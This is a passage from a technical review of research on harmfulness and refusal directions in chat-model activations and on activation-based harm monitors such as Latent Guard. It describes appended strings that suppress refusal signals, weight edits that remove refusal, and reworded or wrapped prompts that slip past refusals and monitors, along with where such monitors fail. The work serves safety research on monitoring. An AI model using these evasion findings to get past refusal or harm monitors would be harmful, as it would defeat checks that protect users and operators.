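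Arditi and colleagues saw a related failure in Qwen 1.8B. They took harmful requests and appended a string designed to prevent refusal. The activations along the refusal direction then resembled those of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. A harm monitor based on that direction would have treated the requests as safe even though they were still harmful, but this was one string on one small model.

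By itself, a high score on a refusal direction supports only the conclusion that the model's state resembles its state on the harmful prompts used to build the direction, most of which it refuses. The developer may also use the score to predict refusal if they have tested it on the same model with similar requests. To interpret it as the model's judgment of harm, they would need to show that it stays high on harmful requests that the model answers and low on harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues tried to find such a score with their harmfulness direction, which they read at the last instruction token.

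## Does the model represent harm separately from refusal?

Zhao and colleagues first found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when they left out the chat template's formatting tokens that follow the user's request. At least part of the refusal decision therefore seems to form at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. The activation at the last instruction token also covers the whole request, so they asked what it contains if the decision forms later.

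They studied Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, both of which most probe training sets lack. None of the requests in this experiment used tricks to get past refusal.

### Which group do the unusual requests join?

At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to harmful requests that the model answered and to harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests lay closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, just before the reply, the pattern reversed, so the requests grouped by whether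 the model refused them.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at the template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only one at which both kinds of unusual request grouped by harm in every model, so a probe that reads a neighbouring token may pick up a mixture of harm and refusal.

"Closer to" is a loose criterion, since an activation barely past the midpoint counts as much as one in the middle of the group. Zhao and colleagues also raise another explanation for the pattern at the last template token. A model might answer a harmful request because it misjudges the request as harmless. The activations could then be grouped by the model's judgment of harm, and match refusal only because that judgment determines whether the model refuses. To rule this out, the researchers had to intervene on the activations.

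### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares a harmfulness direction with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, taken at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction is taken at the last token of the chat template. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so those refusals couldn't show which direction represents harm and which represents refusal.

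To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues devised the reply-inversion test. They restated each request as something the user wants to do, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is how a model might agree to a request, while "No" resembles a refusal. A judgment of harm normally leads to refusal, but in this test it should produce the agreeable word. The typical results were:

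| Request | Answer without steering | Steered with the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction replaced "No" with "Certainly", so the direction can't just be making refusal words more likely. It seems to change how the model interprets the request.

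The harmful request is the more informative test of the refusal direction. When asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, the model already answers "No" without steering, so an unchanged answer might mean only that steering had no effect. For the harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the model's correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", which literally denies that the request could cause harm. If the direction had raised the model's judgment of harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

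*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the harm-direction test on two other models. Steering flipped 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't limited to the original models, but most replies stayed the same. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model, the same study found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions.

There is also some evidence that harm is only one of the inputs to refusal. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace steered the finished OLMo model with harm directions from different stages of its training. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Adding directions from late in training could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. If refusal depended only on the harm direction, subtracting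 it should have removed most refusals.

### Is "No" a refusal?

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused it. If the refusal direction governed refusal, the reader argued, adding it should have made the model decline to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words the model has learned to use when refusing. They expected mixed results without the two prescribed answers, with the model sometimes declining to answer and sometimes still saying something like "No".

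This concession leaves the contrast between the two directions intact, but it weakens the claim that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm. Adding the refusal direction could make "No" much more likely and also make the request seem somewhat more harmful to the model. The model would still say "No", so the test wouldn't detect the change in judgment. Neutral answers, like the labels "A" and "B" that David and Fomin used, would be better because neither resembles a refusal. The harmfulness direction should then move the answer towards whichever letter stands for harm, and the refusal direction should have no consistent effect.

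Even with neutral answers, the test would show only that a direction influences what the model reports about harm. A direction that made a cake recipe look to the model like a recipe for explosives would also change the answer, but only by changing the apparent topic.

### Latent Guard

If the last instruction token contains a judgment of harm that refusal doesn't affect, it could be used to catch requests that the model wrongly answers. That is the idea behind Latent Guard. It compares a request's activation h at that token with two averages, m₁ for refused harmful requests and m₀ for answered harmless ones:

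score = average over layers of [cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)]

If a request's similarity at some layer is 0.70 to the harmful group and 0.62 to the harmless group, that layer contributes the difference, 0.08. If the average across layers is positive, the request is closer to the harmful group and Latent Guard flags it.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so if all the vectors are rescaled to length one, the part in brackets is h·(m₁ − m₀). Latent Guard is therefore a set of difference-of-means probes on rescaled activations, one for each layer, with their scores averaged and the threshold at zero. It differs from an ordinary probe mostly in the choice of token.

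Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard performs about as well as Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and sometimes better. The largest gap was on harmful requests rewritten to persuade the model, where Latent Guard on Qwen2 was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 17.8% accurate. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models refused. When they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, the harm reading hardly changed.

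The 75% is a detection rate, which is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer reports both for plain requests. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on Alpaca and the safe XSTest prompts, Latent Guard detected 57.6% of harmful requests and had an AUROC of 0.959. Llama Guard 3 detected 93.2% on the same data, with an AUROC of 0.994. Latent Guard's advantage therefore seems limited to particular kinds of request. Mishra and colleagues later asked whether Latent Guard catches more than the model's own refusals do.

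### How much depends on the last word?

One drawback of reading harm at the last instruction token is that the activation there starts out as the vector for that token. If the harmful requests in a dataset tend to end with different tokens from the harmless ones, the difference of means will include the difference between those tokens.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how closely the scores follow the ending, using the harm directions from 75 pretraining runs:

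η² = variance between the average scores for each ending token / variance of all scores

Suppose half of the requests end in a full stop and average 3 on the harm direction, while the other half end in something else and average 1. The variance between the averages is then 1. If the variance within each half is 0.25, the total variance is 1.25 and η² is 1/1.25, or 0.8. In the study, the ending token explained the harm direction's scores in 71 of the 75 runs.

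This result mainly shows that we can't use these prompts to tell whether the harmfulness direction tracks harm or the ending. If nearly all the harmful requests end in a full stop and nearly all the harmless ones don't, even a perfect judge of harm would produce scores with a high η², because the ending predicts the label. The study also subtracted the average score for each ending token. In most of its data recipes, the remaining scores agreed between models trained on the same recipe, with a corrected correlation of 0.74, so the harmfulness direction must also contain something that these models share and the ending doesn't explain.

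Comparing languages is another way to test whether a harm direction depends on surface wording. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) computed a separate harm direction for each language in a multilingual model. At layer 11, the directions for the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with each other and about 0.90 with the English one. By that layer, a probe could identify the language of the text only 40% of the time, down from 99.6% at the first layer. Directions that depended on particular English words or endings would not match this well across languages. The measured directions could still depend on the meaning of individual words, because a multilingual model represents an alarming word and its translation in similar ways.

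The same study found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. But the harm signal was weak. At its strongest, the harmful and harmless averages were only 0.95 standard deviations apart. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a gap of d standard deviations gives

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A gap of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. In GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a gap of 5.01, which corresponds to almost perfect separation. Two studies can therefore both report that harm is separate from refusal when one of them has a much fainter harm signal to work with.

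### Models that no longer refuse

A more direct way to rule out refusal as what a probe reads is to probe models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), three from each of four families: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a version of the instruction-tuned model whose weights other developers had edited to remove the refusal direction. Base models have no chat template, so Llorente-Saguer built one vector for each request by taking the highest value of each activation entry across all the request's tokens (max-pooling). The probe's training set was 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

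Its average AUROC was 0.982, and it detected 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the table, the detection rate at that false-alarm rate follows each AUROC:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 (84%) | 0.988 (83%) | 0.981 (72%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 (84%) | 0.979 (79%) | 0.974 (75%) |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 (82%) | 0.988 (86%) | 0.991 (89%) |
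| Gemma-3 | 0.970 (71%) | 0.981 (77%) | 0.980 (74%) |

Llorente-Saguer reports that the edited models match the instruction-tuned ones to within 0.003 on average across the four families. The gap is 0.007 for Qwen2.5, where the detection rate also fell by about 12 points, but the signal is still clearly present. A probe that read only the model's plan to refuse should have failed on the edited models, and also on the base models, which nobody had trained to refuse.

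The signal that survived may still not be a judgment of harm. A probe that relied on the prompts' vocabulary would also pass this test, because editing a model's weights doesn't change the prompts. Other results make this a serious possibility. In three of the study's four model families, the probes already exceeded an AUROC of 0.92 in the early layers, before the model has done much to interpret the request. Even random directions had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 (with the sign flipped where that raised the score), so the harmful and harmless prompts must differ in many ways. Maruyama and Pace had earlier found AUROCs of about 0.9 in an untrained model.

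On the other hand, the probe separated harmful prompts from the safe prompts in XSTest with an average AUROC of at least 0.975 for each of three harmful datasets. Those safe prompts contain alarming words, so the probe wasn't just detecting such words. It could have used other differences in phrasing between XSTest and the harmful datasets.

### Two directions from the same activations

Llorente-Saguer then compared two ways of extracting a direction from the activations of the four instruction-tuned models, using the same labels, layer and chat-formatted requests for both. One pooled the activations over the tokens of the request, and the other used only the activation at the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues did for most of their refusal directions. The resulting directions were 73° apart on average (a cosine of about 0.3), compared with about 88° for random directions in this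 study.

He takes this angle as support for the view that harm and refusal are separate, and also as a sign that the direction a probe finds depends on the method. These interpretations compete. If changing the token position or the pooling can rotate a direction this far, a low cosine between directions from two positions is weak evidence that they represent two concepts. The same problem applies to the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2, because Zhao and colleagues read their two directions at different tokens. Their case depends much more on the reply-inversion test.

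Two directions can also perform similarly despite a large angle between them. When Llorente-Saguer used each direction on the activations meant for the other, the AUROCs were still between 0.91 and 0.99. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are 10 standard deviations apart along the best direction, and the scores have the same spread in every direction. Along a direction 73° away, the averages are still 10 × cos 73°, or 2.9, standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Both directions would be excellent detectors, but they would make mistakes on different requests.

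Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained new probes. The AUROC of the probe on pooled activations changed by at most 0.020, while that of the probe on the last template token fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. Pooled activations therefore contain information about the labels that doesn't depend on the direction at the last template token. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two methods detect the same feature in different ways or two separate features.

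A fairer comparison of harm and refusal would keep the token, layer and pooling fixed and use all four kinds of request. With RH and AH for the average activations of refused and answered harmful requests, and RN and AN for those of refused and answered harmless ones, the directions would be

harm = (RH + AH − RN − AN)/2

refusal = (RH + RN − AH − AN)/2

Both sides of each subtraction then contain equal amounts of the other property, so that property cancels. In the toy example, these formulas give (2, 0) and (0, 2), whereas the ordinary difference between refused harmful and answered harmless requests gives (2, 2). A low cosine between directions built this way would be better evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately, although the groups could still differ in wording.

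### The angle changes with depth

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer, using Zhao and colleagues' choice of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closest around layer 12 of 32 and began to move apart around layer 20. Qwen-2.5-7B had no such peak, and their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. So whether harm and refusal look separate can depend on the layer in one model but hardly at all in another. Latent Guard, which averages over layers, may therefore include some layers where its harm reading is close to a refusal reading.

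The researchers then looked for both directions while the model writes. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, separately for harmful replies (H), harmless replies (B) and refusals of harmful requests (R). They got the harmful replies by removing the model's refusal direction.

harm while writing = H − B

refusal while writing = R − H

They found that harm was readable during a harmful reply, even for some requests with a low harm reading before the reply began. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. That may be true, but by then the harmful text is part of the model's input, so a probe could be responding to its words.

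The cosines between these two directions have an awkward implication. Chua and colleagues report 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27 in Llama, and 0.42 and 0.69 at the same layers in Qwen. If the cosine is positive, then (H − B)·(R − H) is positive, which is the same as

(H − B)·R > (H − B)·H

The average refusal scores higher on the harm direction than the average harmful reply. A monitor that used only this direction would tend to flag refusals more often than harmful replies. This may be because the model often names the harm when it refuses, or because removing the refusal direction changed the activations of the harmful replies. In either case, a direction that separates harmful from harmless replies does not necessarily rank replies by how harmful they are.

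When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can look for the separation over a longer stretch of text. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) probed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at six points as they generated text. The probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the models' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced a strong refusal signal only at the start of the answer. Information about harm was therefore present well before the refusal, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, which rules out memorisation, but the original probes could still have been reading the topic rather than harmfulness.

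### One kind of harm or many?

So far, "harm" has meant whatever separates a mixed set of harmful requests from ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. This makes sense if the model represents fraud and violence differently but refuses both in much the same way.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, came to a different view of the geometry. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. To see how many directions the 55 probes really needed, they used singular value decomposition, which breaks a set of vectors into components at right angles and gives each a strength σ. The share of the strongest component is

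σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

This share was at least 95% at all but one layer, so the 55 probes pointed in almost the same direction. This might suggest that the model has a single general concept of harm.

However, all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, so whatever made those prompts unusual became part of every probe. If each probe's direction is a common part of length c plus its own deviation of typical length s, the strongest component's share is roughly c²/(c² + s²), so a 95% share means c is about 4.4 times s. The common part could be harm, but it could also be the difference between these ten prompts and the style of the harmful dataset. Probes for 55 harmless topics, trained against the same ten prompts, might agree nearly as well. Shah and colleagues don't report that control.

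Their other results also count against a single clean direction. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, the new probes still separated the categories from the harmless prompts with high accuracy. The original probes averaged 90% accuracy on test data from the same sources, but only 65% on a new test that combined HarmBench with school mathematics problems. Some of the words that scored highest had little to do with the category, such as "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" for the weapons probe.

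The 90% is hard to interpret because each category had only ten harmful prompts. If the researchers split the data by prompt, each test set contained about two prompts. If they split it by token, the test tokens came from prompts also used in training. Llorente-Saguer used more prompts and found that removing the harm direction reduced probe performance far more. After the removal, new probes trained on the instruction-tuned models' pooled activations had an average AUROC of only 0.598.

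Maruyama and Pace used up to 1,000 training prompts for each of seven harm categories. The categories never merged into one direction during OLMo's training. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight group. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy was the furthest from the rest. Instruction tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but a gap remained.

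Part of this arrangement was already visible in the untrained model, so that part must come from differences in wording between the categories. The arrangement changed most during the first part of pretraining, so training also shaped it, but nobody has yet separated the learned part from the part due to wording. Together with Zhao and colleagues' result, the arrangement suggests that a single general direction is more like an average over related concepts than a concept of its own.

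### What remains of "the model's concept of harm"

A direction that depends on position, layer, pooling and category measures the model's state at one place, by one method, for one selection of harms, so it can't be *the* model's concept of harm. The model could still have a single concept of harm and encode it in several ways, since it passes information from token to token and transforms it at every layer. But it could also have several partly independent signals, such as one for fraud and one for threats, that agree on most harmful requests and diverge on unusual ones.

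Interventions can help decide between these possibilities. If the readings all come from one judgment, changing that judgment early in the model should change every later reading, along with the model's own answer about harm. If they are separate signals, some of the readings should stay the same. Reply inversion connects one direction to one explicit answer in a few models. Researchers would have to repeat it for the pooled directions, the directions found during the reply and the separate categories before treating them all as measurements of the same thing.

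Because of this dependence on category, the person who assembles the data also helps determine what "harm" means. Suppose that in some model fraud moves the activations by (3, 0) and privacy violations by (0, 3), relative to harmless requests. A developer whose harmful examples are 90% fraud and 10% privacy violations gets an average difference of (2.7, 0.3). Along that direction, a fraud request scores 2.98 and a privacy violation only 0.33. If another developer reverses the proportions, the two scores swap. The model's activations for each request are the same in both cases, but both developers could call their result the model's harmfulness direction.

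## Does a probe's score follow the model's own decision to refuse?

A harm monitor is useful as a second check only if it can disagree with the model's own decision. Zhao and colleagues argued that a reading at the last instruction token can, because the activations there for harmful requests that a model answered were still close to those for other harmful requests. But they had picked out the answered requests for this comparison by running the models without the formatting tokens that follow the request. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those that the model had really answered fell from 88% to 10%. The model refuses most of the extra requests in normal use, so it isn't surprising if they resembled other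 refused requests.

The conclusion could still be right. Mishra and colleagues retested it with the full template on 15 open chat models of up to 32 billion parameters from four developers. They compared 38 "readers", or ways of turning activations into a harm score. These included versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions, each applied at both the last instruction token and the last template token.

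### Why detection scores can't separate judgment from plan

They start from the weighted sum that describes any harm score:

s = aJ + bP + ε

As before, J is the judgment of harm, P is the refusal plan, and ε is the remainder. Mishra and colleagues call a score faithful if J dominates it.

A developer observes only s. Well-trained chat models refuse most openly harmful requests and few ordinary ones, so a score that depends only on J and a score that depends only on P both do well, as in the toy example with two coordinates.

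More varied data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model forms both its judgment and its plan from the same request. The topic of a request for a weapon, for example, raises both J and P. Mishra and colleagues therefore use prompts on which a model's refusals are unusual to look for evidence about whether b dominates, rather than trying to estimate a and b.

A score that reflects only the model's plan to refuse can still detect some harmful requests that the model answers, because the plan can be weak or strong even when the reply isn't a refusal. A model with a 40% tendency to refuse a request may well answer it, but a score of 0.4 would still rank that request above ones the model had no tendency to refuse. However, the score can't detect a harmful request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

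### Holding other models' refusals fixed

For the first tests, Mishra and colleagues used 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts from sources not used to train Latent Guard. Each model refused 198 to 340 of the harmful prompts and 23 to 123 of the harmless ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

Within the harmful prompts alone, AUROC measures how often a prompt that the model refused scored above one that it answered. It should be 0.5 if the score is unrelated to refusal once harm is fixed. Latent Guard at the last instruction token reached 0.71 on the harmful prompts and 0.62 on the harmless ones. Scores above 0.5 don't by themselves show that Latent Guard reads the model's plan to refuse, because a word-count classifier trained on the same 200 examples reached 0.62 and 0.58 without access to the model's activations. More blatant harmful requests score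 higher on the word-count classifier, and every model refuses them more often.

To remove this effect, the researchers measured each prompt's consensus, the share of models from other developers that refused it, and compared only prompts with the same consensus. If half of the other models refused each of two harmful requests, but the model under test refused only one, the difference reflects something specific to that model. With this control, Latent Guard's AUROC at the instruction token fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on harmful prompts and stayed at 0.62 on harmless ones. For each type of prompt, the result was clearly above chance in only six of the 15 models.

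Consensus is an imperfect control because it counts how many models refused a prompt but ignores how close the others came to refusing. Llama Guard 3 takes only the text as input and has no information about the 15 models, yet on a second set of prompts its score still helped to predict their refusals after the researchers controlled for harm and consensus. Its coefficient in that regression was 0.64, twice Latent Guard's at the instruction token. A positive result on such a test is therefore not enough to show that a score reflects the model's plan.

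### Comparing two models where they disagree

Mishra and colleagues' main test compares two models directly. Take models A and B, and keep only the prompts that one of them refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for A's own refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the AUROC of B's score for B's own refusals. Then

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

On these prompts, A answered everything B refused and refused everything B answered. Suppose each prompt gets the same score from both models. Then π_BA, the chance that a prompt B refused scores above one B answered, is also the chance that a prompt A answered scores above one A refused. Ignoring ties, that chance is 1 − π_AB, so Π is exactly 0.

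If the shared score happens to be higher on the prompts that A refused, π_AB might be 0.7. The score must then do badly at predicting B's refusals, with π_BA at 0.3, and

Π = 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0

If each model's score follows its own behaviour instead, both numbers can be high. With 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B,

Π = 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5

The two scores don't need to be on the same scale, since AUROC depends only on ranking. The test also doesn't use harm labels, so a dispute over whether a prompt is harmful can't affect it directly. Zhao and colleagues' comparison did depend on such labels, because the dataset's policy determined which refused requests counted as harmless.

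Π can be misleading for a single pair of models. Suppose A and B share one judgment, but B's score is a noisier measure of it. B's AUROC, which should be 0.3, might then be 0.4, and Π would be 0.1 even though neither score reflects a plan. If A's score were the noisier one, π_AB might fall to 0.6 and Π would be −0.1. Such errors should largely cancel over many pairs, and Mishra and colleagues report the median over 78 pairs. They left two of the 15 models out of this median because phrase matching had mislabelled most of the relevant replies. One model often began its answers with "As an AI", and the other refused by changing the subject.

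For comparison, the researchers also used a score that depends only on the model's plan: the probability that its reply begins with one of eight typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry". This score had a Π of 0.45. It is well below 1 because the first word doesn't determine the whole reply and the refusal labels contain errors.

| Latent Guard | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
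| AUROC for own refusals, harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, with consensus fixed | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for own refusals, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| The same, with consensus fixed | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Π | 0.04 | 0.23 |

At the last instruction token, Latent Guard's score is close to one that all the models share. At the last template token, it varies much more with each model's own behaviour. The same formula trained on the same 200 examples gives both results, so the difference must come from the activations. The difference also develops gradually across the layers, with Π at the template token rising from at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers to between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30%.

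This result supports Zhao and colleagues' two-position account better than their own comparison of groups does, and it covers more models. The separation isn't perfect, since the 95% interval for Π at the instruction token (0.02 to 0.06) excludes zero. In six models, the probe's score still predicted refusals of harmless prompts. Most of these models refuse a lot, and that is where a developer would most want the monitor's output to differ from the model's decision.

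### A model can have its own judgment

Π separates what models share from what is particular to each of them. This isn't quite the same as separating judgment from plan, because models can differ in their judgments too. For example, Llama 2 apparently took the harmless question about buying a can of coke to be about the drug. Suppose A makes this mistake and refuses, while B understands the question and answers. A score that perfectly tracked each model's judgment would be high for A and low for B. Across many such prompts, Π would be positive even if neither score reflected the model's plan to refuse or answer.

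So the 0.23 at the template token could reflect each model's own judgment of harm, which it forms late and then acts on. The low value at the instruction token is slight evidence against this, since idiosyncratic judgments might appear there too. But a model could keep interpreting the request while it processes the template. Mishra and colleagues use what the scores detect to argue that the template token encodes the decision itself.

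### Detection at the model's own false-alarm rate

On new prompts from familiar sources, every activation monitor in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so the scores were too close to compare the monitors. The researchers therefore collected or generated rewordings of existing requests to build a harder set of 2,248 prompts, in which the wording suggested the wrong label. The 1,712 harmful prompts used slang or misspellings, a persuasive justification, or a wrapper designed to stop a model from refusing. Of the 536 harmless prompts, 300 had the same kind of wrapper and 236 contained a word or two that sounded violent or criminal.

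They then treated each model's refusals as a detector of harmful prompts. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. To compare the monitor fairly with each model, they set its threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused, about 24 in the typical case, and counted how many harmful prompts the monitor caught.

| Detector | Π | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
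|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| First-token refusal probability | 0.49 | – | 31.4% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.05 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 0.42 | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.09 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe, last instruction token | 0.09 | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier | 0 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
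| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | 0 | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

All of these values are medians over the 15 models, except the values of Π, which are medians over the pairs. Latent Guard uses its original 200 examples here, while the two probes and the classifiers on word counts and sentence embeddings use 2,000 examples per class. A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate, much smaller language model computes from the text alone. Detectors that read only text always have a Π of zero, because they give each prompt the same score whichever model is under test.

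At the instruction token, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did in 13 models, and clearly more in none. At the template token, it caught more in 12 models and clearly fewer in none. The median gain across models was 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the difference between the two medians in the table. The better-trained probes at the instruction token roughly matched both the refusals and the sentence embeddings, so for this task, activations from models with billions of parameters offered little more than a small text encoder did.

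The title of Mishra and colleagues' paper states the general result that faithful monitors work no better than the model's own behaviour. This result depends on the mix of prompts. When harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, the models refused only 4.7% of them, and most activation readers caught more, up to 26% at the instruction token. When requests used slang and misspellings, the models refused 65%, and most instruction-token readers caught less. A faithful monitor could therefore help a service whose main problem is persuasive framing, though the monitor would still miss about three quarters of those requests.

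### Is the gain just a better reading of the decision?

The reader that beat the refusals most consistently was also strongly tied to them, and this pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of 0.25 or more had median gains of 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. No reader had a Π between those values. No single layer of Latent Guard, at either token, was both independent of the decision to refuse and better than the refusals.

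The pattern is less clear within each position, where the rank correlation between Π and the gain was 0.43 at the instruction token and 0.63 at the template token. It also doesn't hold for detectors in general, since two detectors with a Π of zero beat the refusals. Llama Guard 3 did so in nine models. Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, did so in all 15 and caught 67% of the harmful prompts when given a written definition of harm. An independent judgment could therefore have done much better than the models' behaviour, but the faithful readers didn't recover one.

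Mishra and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the readers at the template token mostly recover the model's decision to refuse. One is that refusal directions catch about as many harmful prompts. A direction built with Arditi and colleagues' method caught 44.5%, almost exactly as many as Latent Guard. This is weak evidence by itself, since that direction may contain harm as well as refusal. Two readers built only from harmful prompts, by contrasting those the model refused with those it answered, provide stronger evidence. They caught 40% and 44%. Harm labels can't directly explain these results, because every prompt used to build the two readers had the same label, although the refused prompts may have been more blatantly harmful.

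Another reason concerns where the gain comes from. Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, h₁ the monitor's detection rate on those, and h₂ its detection rate on the ones the model answered. Then

gain = (1 − r)h₂ − r(1 − h₁)

The monitor loses the refused prompts it misses, so it can outperform the model's own refusals only by flagging prompts that count as answered. For Latent Guard at the template token, the model refuses a median of 32% of prompts (r = 0.32). The monitor flags a median of 94% of the refused prompts (h₁ = 0.94) and 18% of the answered ones (h₂ = 0.18). It therefore loses about 2 points on refused prompts and gains about 12 on answered ones.

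Another language model labelled 135 replies to harmful prompts that phrase matching had classified as answers, and judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words that weren't on the phrase list. Phrase matching does better on simpler prompts. On replies to XSTest, Joad and colleagues found that it agreed with the human consensus about refusal 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. When phrase matching counts a refusal as an answer, a monitor that flags the prompt is credited with a catch even though the model had already refused.

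But the audit covers answers in general, not specifically those that Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 flagged replies. Two were refusals, about half hedged or sanitised the answer, and three or four complied outright. Twelve openings are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that near-refusals don't account for the whole gain. A proper count would require judging the full replies to the flagged prompts.

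The third reason is an experiment with the amount of training data. If the score at the template token reads a judgment of harm, more harm labels should improve it. If it reads the plan, more harm labels should pull it away from the plan and make it worse. For a linear probe at that token, the results were:

| Examples per class | Π | Median gain over refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | +8.2 points |
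| 500 | 0.18 | +3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | −2.5 points |

The same labels helped at the instruction token, where the share of harmful prompts caught by a linear probe rose from 26% with 100 examples per class to 32% with 2,000. This is evidence against the objection that the larger training set simply taught the probe more shortcuts peculiar to its sources. I think this is the strongest of the three arguments, because if the probe were reading a judgment of harm, more harm labels should have helped at either token.

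The experiment also complicates the idea that each token has its own content, because the activation at the template token evidently contains both the model's judgment of harm and its plan to refuse. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probes at the two tokens had similar values of Π (0.09 and 0.12) and caught similar shares of harmful prompts (32% and 30%). Latent Guard uses only the class averages, and the refusal plan dominates the difference between them at the template token, so its gain there stayed at about 7 points however many examples it had. Whether a probe reads the judgment or the plan therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on which token it reads.

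### Where activations did better than text

Activations clearly beat sentence embeddings in two places. One was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where a linear probe at the instruction token had an AUROC 0.11 higher than logistic regression on embeddings. Both were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, and the probe's advantage was clear in all 15 models. The activations seem to retain something about the underlying request that a small text encoder loses when the framing changes.

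The other case involves harmless requests that contain alarming words. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on those prompts alone, the linear probe beat the refusals by 47 points and the neural-network probe by 49. The neural network on sentence embeddings and Llama Guard 3 each gained only 3 points. The two probes had a Π of about 0.09, so their scores are faithful and still beat the model's behaviour, which is what Latent Guard was supposed to provide.

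This result has limits. The training data included harmless requests from over-refusal benchmarks, which are very similar to the test prompts. That similarity can't fully explain the result, because the embedding classifiers had the same training data and didn't learn the distinction. A bigger problem is that, at the threshold that gave the 47-point gain, the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with a wrapper, whereas the models refused 4% of them. The probe had learned not to flag prompts just for alarming words, but it gave false alarms on a different kind of harmless request, so an operator who receives both kinds can't use that threshold.

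### Why two comparisons with Llama Guard 3 disagree

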